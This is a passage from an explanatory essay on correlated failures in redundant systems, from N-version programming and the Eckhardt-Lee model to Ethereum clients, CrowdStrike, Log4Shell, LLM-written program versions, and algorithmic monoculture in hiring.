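Every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities, so where the programmers studied did not explain the overlap. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders. Knight and Leveson thought these mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' understanding of mathematics, not from an unclear specification. Earlier use in another experiment had already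 helped to correct the specification.

Most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their studies, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Professionals working on larger systems might make different mistakes. However, the group's most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. The researchers had concluded only that the method could be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it was useless.

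Testing cannot easily show whether versions of a very reliable system fail independently, because checking that two versions fail together less than once in a billion runs would take billions of test runs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at this level, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

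### The Eckhardt-Lee model

Even programmers who never communicate can be expected to produce versions that fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why with a simple model. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that programmers might write for a task that fail on input x. It measures how difficult the input is. If two programs come from this population at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

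P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate, and Var(θ) is the variance in difficulty between inputs. If the versions failed independently, only the first term would remain. Unless every input is equally difficult, the variance is positive and two versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and make half of all programs fail, while each of the others makes only 0.1% of programs fail. The average failure rate is:

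E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599

If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.00599², or about 0.000036. The actual probability is:

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² = 0.0025

This is about 70 times higher. If the first version fails, the second has a 42% chance of failing too, because most failures occur on hard inputs.

Voting barely helps in this example. A majority vote among three versions fails on 0.50% of inputs, compared with 0.60% for a single version. If the versions failed independently, the vote would fail on 0.01%. Adding more versions makes almost no difference, because the majority is still wrong half the time on hard inputs.

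Adding versions can even make the system worse. If 60% of programs, rather than half, fail on each hard input, a single version fails on 0.70% of all inputs. Three versions reduce this to 0.65%, but seven raise it to 0.71%, because the majority in a larger group is more likely to make the mistake that most programmers make.

For versions to fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, they must come from methods with different hard inputs. If the second program comes from a method with its own separate 1% of hard inputs, the chance of a joint failure is about 0.000011, less than a third of the chance if failures were independent. It is therefore useful to judge diversity by where versions fail, not by how different their code looks. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but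 may also make the versions more alike.

The model assumes that inputs arrive at random, as in normal use, so its probabilities do not apply when an attacker searches for an input on which both versions fail.

### Flaws shared between operating systems

Operating systems are a natural place to look for such overlap because different organisations wrote them over many years with no experiment in mind. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2014) used 18 years of entries in the US National Vulnerability Database to count the flaws that affected more than one of 11 systems, including versions of Windows, Linux, Solaris and the BSD family.

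Several combinations of systems shared few flaws. Systems from the same family, such as two versions of Windows, shared many more flaws than systems from different families. The overlap also shrank when the researchers left out flaws in bundled applications and flaws that an attacker could not exploit remotely. Choosing systems carefully, rather than by brand name, could therefore avoid most of the known shared flaws.

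The count of shared database entries may understate the overlap between two systems, because the database contains only flaws that people have found and reported, and researchers may examine one system much more closely than the other. The count may also overstate the overlap, because a shared entry does not guarantee that the same exploit works on both systems.

### Ethereum's several clients

Ethereum, the blockchain behind the currency ether, is probably the fullest live test of independently written versions of the same software. Thousands of computers maintain a common record of transactions. Their owners, called validators, deposit ether and vote on each addition to the record. Several teams each write their own version of the software from a shared specification. Each validator needs an execution client, which processes transactions, and a consensus client, which handles the voting.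 The project encourages validators to choose less common clients but does not require it.

An addition becomes final, and in practice irreversible, when validators with at least two-thirds of the deposits vote for it. The damage from a faulty client therefore depends on how much of the deposited ether its users control:

| Share using the faulty client | Likely result |
|---|---|
| **Less than one-third** | The others can still finalise the correct record |
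| **Between one-third and two-thirds** | Neither group has enough votes, so nothing becomes final |
| **More than two-thirds** | The faulty client can finalise an incorrect record by itself |

The last case is the most dangerous. Validators who helped to finalise the wrong record cannot switch to the right one without losing part of their deposit, because the rules punish contradictory votes. The penalty grows when many validators break the rules at about the same time, which gives large operators a financial reason to avoid the most popular client. In the middle case, the network gradually reduces the deposits of validators who are not voting until the rest hold two-thirds of the total deposits again.

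If five clients are equally common, a bug in one affects 20% of the deposits and does not stop the network. If two fail at once, 40% of the deposits are affected and additions to the record cannot become final. A wrong record would become final only if at least four clients made the same mistake.

In January 2024, a bug stopped the execution client Nethermind, which about 8% of validators used, and the rest of the network carried on. It was partly luck that the bug was not in Geth, the most popular execution client, which by most estimates well over two-thirds of validators then used. In December 2025, soon after a network upgrade, a fault in the consensus client Prysm reduced the share of validators voting to about 75%. The network continued to finalise because this was still above the required two-thirds.

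Variety worked less well when clients shared a weakness. In May 2023, Prysm and another consensus client, Teku, handled old votes in a way that overloaded many of the computers running them. Finality stopped twice, first for about 25 minutes and the next day for just over an hour. Other clients coped better and kept adding blocks, which helped the network recover without anyone restarting it.

A more serious failure happened in February 2025 on Holesky, a test network where the ether has no real value. Three execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong deposit contract address in their Holesky settings. They accepted a block that correctly configured clients rejected, and most validators used one of the three. Finality did not return for about two weeks. Separate teams had written the three clients, but the same configuration error made them fail together.

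These incidents were all accidents, so they are weak evidence about how well the network would withstand a deliberate attack.

### Versions written by language models

The main practical objection to N-version programming used to be the cost of several teams. Language models have made extra versions cheap, so the remaining question is whether those versions fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs from the original specification. Of these, 48 passed the 200-test screening, and 27 of the 48 made no mistakes on a million new inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

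Most of these failures came from one geometrical mistake. The program has to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form a wide, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

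Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three versions, with each group deciding by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages make the benefit look larger than it would be for a typical version, because one program failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the average 387 failures. Like voting, better testing is good at removing one unusually bad program.

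The published totals are exactly what would result if 18 versions failed on the same 419 inputs and two others shared 10 different failures. If so, 5,406 of the 17,296 groups of three contain at least two of the 18 and get all 419 inputs wrong. With the worst program left out, voting would reduce the average number of failures only from about 173 to 123. Nearly all of the remaining failures would come from the mistake the 18 share, which voting cannot correct when two of the three versions make it.

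In a larger test covering more kinds of task, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examined programs written for 224 programming-contest problems, using 12 models, five languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests and measured how often the others failed on the same inputs. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs had failures that overlapped significantly more than they would if they were independent. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% did.

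The Eckhardt-Lee model predicts some of this overlap, since the statistical test treats all inputs within each group as equally difficult. The overlap need not mean that one model learned a mistake from another, but the cause makes little difference to someone relying on a vote.

Nogueira and colleagues measured an average reliability of 0.88 for a single version, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Groups of three achieved only 43% of the improvement they would have if their versions had failed independently. When all three came from the same model, the figure fell to 27%. Changing the programming language helped a little, and asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

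Groups of three programs from a single model were slightly more reliable than mixed groups (0.92 versus 0.90), even though they gained less from voting. This is presumably because the stronger models contributed more of the programs that passed the first screening. Adding a weaker model for variety can therefore make a group less reliable overall.

Which models were paired also mattered. On a measure of shared failures where zero means the models fail independently, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80, while Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 2.40. Most of these models are well behind the best available in late 2026, so the particular pairs are less useful as advice than the method of measuring where candidate models fail before combining them.

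## What running different systems costs, and the parts they still share

Each extra system gives an organisation's staff more to maintain. Adding one that nobody has time to look after can make the organisation less reliable, just as adding a weaker language model for variety can make a group of programs less reliable. Products from different suppliers also often share components, so a buyer may take on the extra work and still be exposed to a single shared flaw.

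### Why identical machines are easier to repair

When every machine runs the same software, staff can test a patch once and install it everywhere. They get to know one system well, and an auditor who finds a dangerous setting on one machine knows to look for it on the rest.

Running several systems slows patching. Suppose a team needs two days to test and install a patch, however many machines it covers. A flaw in a component shared by four systems requires four patches. If the team handles them one after another, it finishes after two, four, six and eight days, so the average machine stays vulnerable for five days instead of two. Four teams could finish in two days, but the organisation would have to pay for all four.

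Different systems also need interfaces to exchange data. Connecting every pair directly takes six connections for four systems and 45 for ten. A common data format makes this simpler, but the code that reads the format may become a shared weakness.

Running more systems also creates more chances for configuration errors, which is why the 2007 Air Force workshop favoured starting with a monoculture. If each standard configuration has a 5% chance of containing a dangerous mistake, the chance that at least one of four contains one is about 19%, although a mistake in a single shared configuration would be on every machine. The 5% would probably rise if the same staff had to divide their attention between four systems.

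Whether variety is worth this trouble depends partly on what outages cost. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites an estimate from New Relic, a software company, that serious outages cost businesses an average of $1.85 million an hour. At that rate, a backup system costing $1 million a year pays for itself if it prevents a little over half an hour of serious outage annually. But New Relic sells outage-monitoring tools, and a few very large companies could be raising the average. Haranas also cites an Uptime Institute survey in which 57% of operators put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000. For many of the others, a backup costing $1 million a year would be hard to justify.

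### An intruder needs only one way in

A second system is often worse protected than the first, because fewer staff understand it. Suppose an organisation's main system has a 5% chance of a break-in each year and its second system has a 20% chance. If either one gives access to the same secret files, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing the files is 24% a year.

Dividing the files between the systems helps only partly. If each holds half and an intruder cannot move between them, the chance of losing every file is 1%, compared with 5% if the main system held everything. But the average loss rises from 5% of the organisation's files to 12.5%.

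The same two systems give much better protection when one is placed behind the other, which is called pyramiding, than when they run side by side, which is called mixing. If outsiders can reach the main system only through a gateway that runs the second, an intruder has to break into both, and the chance of that is 1% if the two share no flaws. Pyramiding fails if the gateway stores the passwords for the main system, because breaking into the gateway is then enough.

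### Android's slow patches and the Stagefright flaws

Google develops Android, but dozens of manufacturers adapt it to their own phones, so a fix from Google may have to go through the manufacturer and sometimes the mobile carrier before it reaches users.

In 2015, Daniel Thomas, Alastair Beresford and Andrew Rice of the University of Cambridge measured the delay in security updates on about 20,400 phones whose owners had installed a research app. On average, 87.7% of the phones were exposed to at least one of 11 known critical vulnerabilities, and a typical phone received 1.26 updates a year. The researchers identified manufacturers as the main bottleneck, and Google's Nexus phones did considerably better than average. People who volunteer for a research app may not be typical owners, but the gap between Nexus and other phones is what one would expect if the case for uniformity is right.

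That July, Joshua Drake of the security company Zimperium announced several flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that handles video and audio. An attacker could exploit them by sending a video message, which some phones would process before the owner opened it. Zimperium estimated that 950 million phones were vulnerable. Manufacturers had changed Android in different ways but left the shared media code in place, so nearly all Android phones had the flaws.

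It did make the flaws harder to exploit. An attack had to fit the layout of memory on each model, and most phones also randomised that layout with ASLR. Mark Brand of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, showed that the randomisation was weak. On the Nexus 5 he tested, a crucial library had only 256 possible positions, and the media program restarted after each crash, so an attacker could guess again every five seconds. An attacker who could keep guessing would have an even chance of success within about 15 minutes.

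In 2016, the Israeli company NorthBit published an attack that first found out a phone's memory layout, so attackers didn't have to guess it. The attack worked best on the Nexus 5 and needed slight modifications for phones from HTC, LG and Samsung. The differences between models therefore gave attackers some extra work, but they did not have to find a new flaw for each model.

In early 2017, Adrian Ludwig, who led Android security at Google, said that the company still had no confirmed case of criminals using the Stagefright flaws against phone owners. But Google could easily have missed attacks on a few carefully chosen people. Device differences were also only one of several obstacles to attackers, since messaging apps had stopped processing videos automatically and some phones had received patches. There is direct evidence that Android's variety delayed patches, but much weaker evidence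 that it stopped attacks.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its Falcon software. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) puts the number of disabled devices at about 8.5 million. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many were in airlines, hospitals and banks. As with the Slammer worm in 2003, a small share of machines was enough to cause widespread disruption.

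In a published analysis, CrowdStrike traced the crashes to one of the small files that Falcon regularly downloads, which describe new attack techniques. The file contained a rule that used 21 pieces of information, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program had never read it. The new rule made it read past the end of the list, and it crashed. Because this part of Falcon runs in the kernel, Windows crashed too, and on many machines it crashed again at every restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand.

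Macs and Linux machines running Falcon did not fail, because the file was only for Windows. A company that ran some of its essential work on those machines, or used a different security product on part of its Windows fleet, had a working backup.

A staged rollout could also have limited the damage, without a second supplier. In a staged rollout, a company sends an update to a few machines, checks that they keep working, and only then sends it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and noticed the crashes before continuing, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Many customers already delayed new versions of the Falcon program as a precaution, but their settings did not apply to the files describing new attacks. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts for those files and given customers more control over when they arrive.

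A staged rollout creates variety for a short time, because some machines run the new version while others still run the old one. The machines still waiting have no protection against whatever the update was meant to stop. If a bad update and a successful attack would do equal harm, waiting makes sense only when a bad update is more likely than such an attack during the delay. CrowdStrike's file would have crashed the test machines almost immediately, so even an hour's wait would probably have been worth it.

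### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a cluster of failures affected several large organisations within a week. Nield (2026), in *'Plan for more disruption, not less'*, calls it the worst week of major outages in 13 years. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, give the explanations that were public by 25 November:

| | What happened | Reported cause |
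|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft, 11 November** | Email and workplace tools failed worldwide | A server upgrade failed because of a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| **Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November** | Flights across the United States stopped for more than four hours | A malfunction in the agency's network |
| **JPMorgan Chase, 16 November** | Payments were delayed | A software bug affecting internal hardware |
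| **Apple, 17 November** | The App Store and other services were disrupted | An internal update |
| **National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November** | An internal network for classified information went offline | Security patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

United Airlines and Marriott also had failures that week. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) writes that the absence of an attack is the frightening part.

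Only the NSA outage has a reported connection to flaws discovered by AI. In October, AI helped find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and the authorities urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not come back up as expected after patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. The two accounts are compatible, since staff often install patches during maintenance.

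Microsoft said AI and AI agents did not cause its outage, but it did not explain what the original network fix was for, so it is unclear whether the fix was related to a security flaw. None of the other explanations mentions a rush to fix security flaws. It would therefore be wrong to blame the whole cluster of outages on AI-driven patching, although Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that the PHP work also caused some smaller outages and delays elsewhere.

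The Microsoft case also shows a limit of staged rollouts. The company began deploying the network fix during the summer, but the defect did not cause the outage until November. A trial on a few machines can catch a fault that appears within hours, but it will probably miss one that depends on a later upgrade.

The PHP alert made it harder to choose between patching quickly and patching cautiously. Once a patch is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs, and they now use AI to do this faster. Every organisation that uses PHP therefore has a reason to install the patch quickly, at about the same time as the others. If the patch or its installation goes wrong, many of them may fail together.

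### Shared components inside different products

Programmers build most software partly from free packages that other people have written. Two rival products can therefore contain the same flaw even if their makers have never worked together.

Log4j is one such package. Programs written in Java use it to keep logs, which are records of events such as failed logins. In December 2021, its developers disclosed a flaw, named Log4Shell, that made Log4j treat certain text as an instruction to fetch and run code from another computer. An attacker could type the text into a login box or a game's chat window and take over the server that logged it. Cisco, IBM and VMware all had affected products, so a customer who bought from several of them could be vulnerable through each.

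Google researchers counted more than 17,000 affected packages in the main public collection of Java software, about 4% of the total. Most used Log4j only through another package that depended on it, and many companies did not know they had it. This indirect use also slowed repairs, because after the Log4j developers corrected their code, each supplier had to put the new version into its products and each customer had to install the result. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded in July 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

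Log4Shell thus had the wide reach of a flaw in a monoculture and the slow patching of a varied population of systems. The Stagefright flaws on Android had been much the same. But Log4Shell did less damage than many people had feared, and the review board knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure using it.

AI products also share components. LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program send requests to models from many companies through one interface. In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to the public index that programmers install Python packages from. The added code searched computers for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's developers believed the attackers had got in through a compromised security scanner that the project used.

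LiteLLM makes it easier to use different models, which also made the compromise more dangerous. A product that can switch between five companies' models may keep the access keys for all five in one place. An attacker who breaks in there could steal all of them, however well each AI company protects its own systems.

Organisations that updated Log4j promptly were safer, but those that installed the newest LiteLLM during the few hours when the poisoned versions were available were exposed. Those that kept an older version of LiteLLM were not. A short delay before routine updates would have avoided the LiteLLM attack, but the same delay could have been disastrous for a flaw like Log4Shell, which attackers were already exploiting.

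### Three chatbots out on one morning

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages during the same few hours. Walker (2026) writes in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. No common cause, such as a failure at a shared cloud provider, has come to light.

Claude's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ChatGPT's problems started at about 14:43. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Anthropic described an infrastructure issue without naming an outside provider. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).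 The public status pages of Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare showed no major incident at the time.

Claude and Grok began to fail within seven minutes of each other, which makes a shared cause more plausible for those two than for ChatGPT. Coincidence is still possible. If each service had a noticeable outage on 1 day in 20, independently of the others, all three would have one on the same day about once in 22 years. At 1 day in 10, this would happen about once in three years. Outages within a few hours of each other would be rarer, so the timing is a reason to look for a common cause, but it does not show that there was one.

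Services can also fail together without sharing any equipment. When one chatbot stops working, some of its users move to another, and the sudden extra traffic could overload the second one. OpenAI's explanation gives no sign that this happened, but anyone who relies on a second chatbot as a backup should consider whether it could handle many other people switching to it at the same time.

The Microsoft failure in November was a clearer case of dependence on one cloud company. Haranas lists OpenAI, Anthropic, police departments, schools and governments among those affected. This shows that AI companies rely on some of the same services as their customers, but not that their chatbots failed. Haranas attributes the year's major cloud outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks.

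### How an insurer sees shared AI risks

Insurers have a financial reason to find hidden connections between their customers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of an AI-related claim each year. If the risks are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will see more than 20 in fewer than 1 year in 500. If all the companies depend on one component that fails in 1 year in 100, the average is still ten claims a year, but all 1,000 companies file their claims at once.

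In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a study, *The AI resilience challenge*, which distinguishes two ways for losses to spread. Concentration means that many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure. Correlation means that separate systems make similar mistakes because they have similar data, designs or ways of reaching decisions, even if they share no supplier. Failures of either kind could spread across entire industries, according to the University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026).

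Cueto describes the study's four risk zones. The first contains limited, easily understood losses that existing insurance can in principle cover. The second contains losses that have a clear cause but can affect many companies together. The third contains errors that are hard to explain or to assign to anyone, and the fourth contains systemic failures whose scale and causes nobody can determine well in advance. For especially large losses, the study suggests that insurers and governments may have to share the cost, as some countries already do for natural disasters and terrorism.

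The zones are based on 50 interviews that the St. Gallen researchers conducted between July and September 2026, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The study is therefore best read as an informed account of what worries a large insurer. Its central distinction is sound, and Log4Shell and the CrowdStrike failure are clear examples of concentration outside AI.

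Zurich recommends that companies trace their AI dependencies beyond their direct suppliers and test whether they can switch to an alternative during a disruption. Such a test is a good way to find concentration, because a backup that relies on the same cloud service will stop working too. It is much less likely to reveal correlation, because a backup model can start up normally and still misjudge the same loan applications as the model it replaced. The company will not find this out unless it gives both models the same cases and compares their mistakes.

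## Shared algorithms and correlated errors among AI models

Researchers have compared mistakes among hiring systems and among hundreds of language models. Systems that judge the same cases often fail on the same ones, but researchers disagree about how much of the overlap comes from shared flaws and how much from cases that are hard for any system. A shared algorithm can also do harm when it works as intended and nobody is attacking it.

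### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The recruiters judge independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

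Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, Ann, Ben and Cal, who are worth 10, 6 and 2 to either firm. A recruiter usually ranks them correctly but mistakenly puts Ann last 20% of the time. The algorithm makes the same mistake only 5% of the time. If each firm uses its own recruiter and the recruiters err independently, Ann goes without a job only when both make the mistake, which happens 4% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, she goes without a job whenever it makes the mistake, which happens 5% of the time.

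The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires:

| | Competitor uses a recruiter | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses a recruiter** | 7.84 | 7.66 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 8.26 | 7.80 |

A firm gains by choosing the algorithm whatever its competitor does. But when both choose it, each averages 7.80, slightly less than the 7.84 each would average if they used separate recruiters. In this example, the firms' individual and joint interests conflict in this way when the algorithm overlooks Ann between 4% and about 7.7% of the time. At lower rates, the shared algorithm beats separate recruiters, and at higher rates, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm does better with its own recruiter.

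Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a trap exists whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list. This gives the firm that hires second a reason to prefer its own ranking to a copy of its competitor's. Second, the firm that hires second must do better, on average, when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

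The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors in which a ranking is less likely the further it is from the true one. But with some other kinds of random error and 15 candidates, the second firm can do better by copying its competitor, and in one other widely used model, sharing makes no difference.

The losses also tend to be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, in which the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But a small loss could last a long time because no sudden failure would draw attention to it.

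### When every system fails the same person

A shared algorithm may cost the firms little and still be very bad for Ann. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term outcome homogenization for the extent to which the same people or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. For k systems, they measure it as:

H = P(all k systems fail the same person) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

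Here f₁ is the failure rate of the first system, f₂ that of the second, and so on. The denominator is the probability that all the systems would fail the same person if their failures were independent, so H is 1 when joint failures occur at that rate. If three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of borrowers and their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse the same 0.1% of borrowers. If they all refuse the same 2% instead, H is 20. If they use the same algorithm, they all refuse the same 10%, and H is 100.

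Systems can have a high H without sharing a component. In the Eckhardt-Lee example, where programs fail mostly on hard inputs, H was about 70 even though the programmers had worked separately.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested whether sharing components raises H. They trained models for several prediction tasks on credit and census records, either all on the same people's records or each on a separate random sample from the same source. The models were about equally accurate either way, but those trained on shared records usually had a higher H.

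Sharing a foundation model gave less consistent results. In one experiment, models had to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Failures overlapped less among models built on CLIP, a foundation model for images, than among models trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models trained from scratch all learned the same quirks of that collection, while CLIP's much broader training made this less likely. Failures also overlapped more when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top than when they retrained the whole model. Two products with the same foundation model may therefore share fewer errors than two small models trained on the same narrow data.

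Training several models on the same dataset can reduce joint failures, depending on the source of the errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by random choices during training from errors caused by the data. Retraining a model may correct an error caused only by an unlucky random choice. For a suitably stable training method, the chance that every model fails falls exponentially with the number of models.

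Retraining does not help if the data contain no evidence about the case. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 applicants belongs to an unusual but well-qualified group. A random training set of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on it may then reject the whole group. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, only more independent data can reduce this kind of joint failure.

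Commercial systems also tend to fail together. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of image, text and speech systems from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. In every group of systems in the study, joint failures and joint successes were more common than they would be if the systems erred independently. When one system became more accurate, the improvement mostly benefited people whom the other systems already served correctly.

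### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of a shared hiring system in actual use. It examines pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games, using company records from December 2018 to December 2022 that cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

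Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model then screened each applicant, and on average about 42% of applications got no recommendation. The researchers count these as rejections because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for people to read.

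About 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten got no recommendation. If every position had rejected 42% of applicants independently, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough, but the researchers' baseline used each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed share of people with no recommendation was significantly higher than that baseline for every number of applications. The 4% is only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, and 84% of all applicants applied only once.

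One likely reason for the overlap is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a bad session could affect every application in that period. Forty-two of the models were also used for positions at more than one company, although few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants were rejected by every company they applied to about as often as they would have been if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

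The comparison is weaker than it looks because the designers of the fictitious applications made them about equally attractive apart from traits such as race and age, so the companies had little reason to agree on who was best. Real applicants differ much more, so even independent recruiters would repeatedly reject some of them. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside measure of applicants' quality, so their data show that the decisions were strongly correlated but not how many were mistakes.

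They also asked what would have happened if people had applied more widely. pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers limited each person to models that other applicants linked to the ones that had already assessed that person. People needed to apply to 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

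Averages across all of a vendor's clients can hide a flaw in particular models. American regulators generally look more closely when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most-selected group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, pymetrics had no such gap for any racial group. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about 11% had one for Black applicants and 5% had one for Asian applicants.

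### A fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics have exaggerated these dangers. (Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 hiring model.) Their main reply is that a shared algorithm cannot reduce the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm, though sharing changes who those ten are. When employers share an algorithm, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on down the list.

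This does not contradict the pymetrics results, which are about recommendations rather than jobs. Hedden and Raghavan think passing the first screening has little value for someone who does not get the job, though they accept that an interview can provide practice and encouragement. They also consider whether a shared algorithm would leave the same people unemployed year after year. It would if its rankings depended only on permanent traits, but a reasonable algorithm would also take into account new qualifications and recent work. Separate algorithms can also leave someone without a job year after year, even if that person moves up in every employer's ranking.

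Sharing an algorithm also affects how applicants try to improve their chances. If all employers use the same one, a trick that raises applicants' scores without making them better at the job works everywhere. If each employer has its own, a trick may work at only one, while real improvement helps at all of them. But an applicant needs only one job, so it may still be worth learning the trick for one employer. Separate algorithms also benefit people who have the means to send many applications. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that these considerations do not clearly favour either arrangement.

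They give more weight to the loss of information. Many independent algorithms together provide more information than one, but a shared system can recover this advantage by averaging all their scores, a method called ensembling. In their simulations of 1,000 candidates, the ensemble produced the best hires, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. Each algorithm's estimate of a candidate had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 25 such estimates reduces this to 0.1 if the errors are independent. Averaging does not remove errors the algorithms share, and ensembling requires paying to build every algorithm.

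Perhaps the most compelling objection, for Hedden and Raghavan, is that a shared algorithm may stop exploring. If the first few recruiters ignore a good candidate, a shared platform may stop showing that candidate to anyone, while separate systems each have their own chance to find them. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, separate systems were better than an ordinary shared one at finding the best options, although an ensemble did about as well as the separate systems.

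The argument about jobs does not apply to security. The number of vacancies limits how many people employers can hire or exclude, but no similar limit applies to how many computers or AI products one exploit can break. Hedden and Raghavan recognise this kind of exception in film prizes, where a ranking shared by all juries would probably exclude more actors because every jury can choose the same one. Similarly, using an exploit on one product does not prevent its use on another.

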